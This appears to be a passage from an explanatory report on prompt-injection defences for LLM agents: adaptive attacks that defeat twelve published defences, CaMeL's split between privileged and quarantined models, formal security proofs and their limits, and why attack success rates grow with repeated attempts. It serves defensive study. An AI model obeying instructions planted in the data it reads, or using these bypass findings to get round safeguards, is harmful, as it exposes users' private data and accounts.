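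Without the added tools, four models chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time. After 1,000 trials with the tools, Yeon and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that an agent passes at most about 20% of trials. Part of the drop comes from the agent having ten chances to fail, but the upper bound on the pass rate was already 50% after one round. Reacting to the agent's choices also lowered the bound, which was 37% for a version of the attack that made the same number of attempts without seeing those choices.

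The 20% is an upper bound on the agent's success even in the worst case, because a cleverer attacker with the same permissions could only lower it. Similarly, a trained Go opponent's wins put a lower bound on exploitability. A high upper bound on success would not show that an agent is safe.

### Twelve defences tested again

Most defences for language models are backed by tests rather than proofs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of them. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised it. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

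| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
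| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

For language models, these results show that a low success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence about new ones, as Athalye and colleagues found for image classifiers in 2018. The tests differed, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences, and they don't measure how often ordinary criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", though they accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks.

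### Separating instructions from data

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and to limit what can happen when it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced the best-known example, CaMeL.

1. A "privileged" model sees Alice's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch Bob's last email, find the address, send the minutes there.
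2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted email. Before sending anything, it checks whether its rules allow the minutes to go to an address with that label.

If the email also contains an instruction to pay an invoice, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no payment step. The email could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, which is why the interpreter labels the data. A rule against untrusted addresses would stop the attack, but it would also block Alice's request, so the system might ask her to confirm.

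This kind of guarantee doesn't require a norm. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal language that can express CaMeL's design, that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that the system's checks treat as trusted. The theorem holds for emails of any length and content, as long as the labels are correct.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a collection of tool-using tasks with instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

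The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its answers. If Alice asks which of three suppliers is cheapest, a planted sentence can make the quarantined model name the wrong one. If Alice then places the order herself, the agent has broken no rule. Information can also leak through side channels, as the CaMeL paper demonstrates on its own system. For example, if a program fetches a web page only when a private balance is above 1,000 dollars, whoever runs the page can learn from the request that the balance is above that amount.

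*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL checks each step locally and has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole run, such as that the agent eventually confirm every booking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs are written in a subset of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information flows.

### What a proof about the whole agent assumes

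*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never follows planted instructions. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't leak. An assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes this test even if a planted instruction triggers the reply, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. The assistant fails if the instruction also extracts a password reset code.

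In the main theorem, a "fence" removes every tool that a planted instruction could call. Every plan is relatively secure if the fence goes up no later than the first untrusted read and never comes down. Putting it up between reading the email and looking up a secret is too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. The fence also stops the agent from sending a reply that Alice wants. A monitor that blocks every call would also pass the test, so someone has to check separately that the agent is still useful.

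The theorem allows the attacker to choose any text, but it assumes that each planted instruction triggers at most one tool call and that the model follows instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model if seeing a secret or a refusal from the monitor affects when it follows instructions. This is a serious restriction, because language-model agents often try something else when a tool call fails.

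The theorem also covers only leaks, so an agent that deletes Alice's files on a stranger's instructions could still satisfy it. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, and systems of several agents. In such a system, Alice's agent might be allowed to share her calendar with a colleague's agent, which might be allowed to post on a public page. Each agent would follow its own rules, but the calendar would become public unless its labels were passed on with it.

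Systems of this type have also had few tests against attackers who know their design. Narisetty and colleagues ran one such test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues used a small model and a single attack template, and say a stronger attack might do better.

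### Proofs about the surrounding software

CaMeL's interpreter and Dongol's monitor are ordinary programs, and a bug in either could let an attacker bypass the rules. Proving such programs correct has traditionally been expensive. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make this much cheaper, partly because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a language model writes.

Such proofs cover the software around a policy and don't establish what the policy will do. An email library with no memory errors will still send Alice's bank statements to a stranger if the agent issues that command. But the same technique could cover the part of an agent that enforces the rules, which is far smaller than a language model and whose behaviour can be specified.

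### What measured attack rates can promise

Developers usually report robustness to prompt injection as the measured success rate of attacks. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites one such rate from the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The card also reports that the related model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. A review of the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes further improvement against injections hidden in material the agent reads.

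Such a rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The observed 63.0% suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so the single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

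Attack success rates are useful for comparing models under the same test and for estimating losses from familiar attacks. If a particular attacker fails in 1,000 independent trials, the defender can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than 0.3% of the time. That conclusion doesn't extend to a new attacker, as the twelve defences showed, and a new model version or an extra tool would require new trials. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit of 50 dollars a day regardless of these rates.
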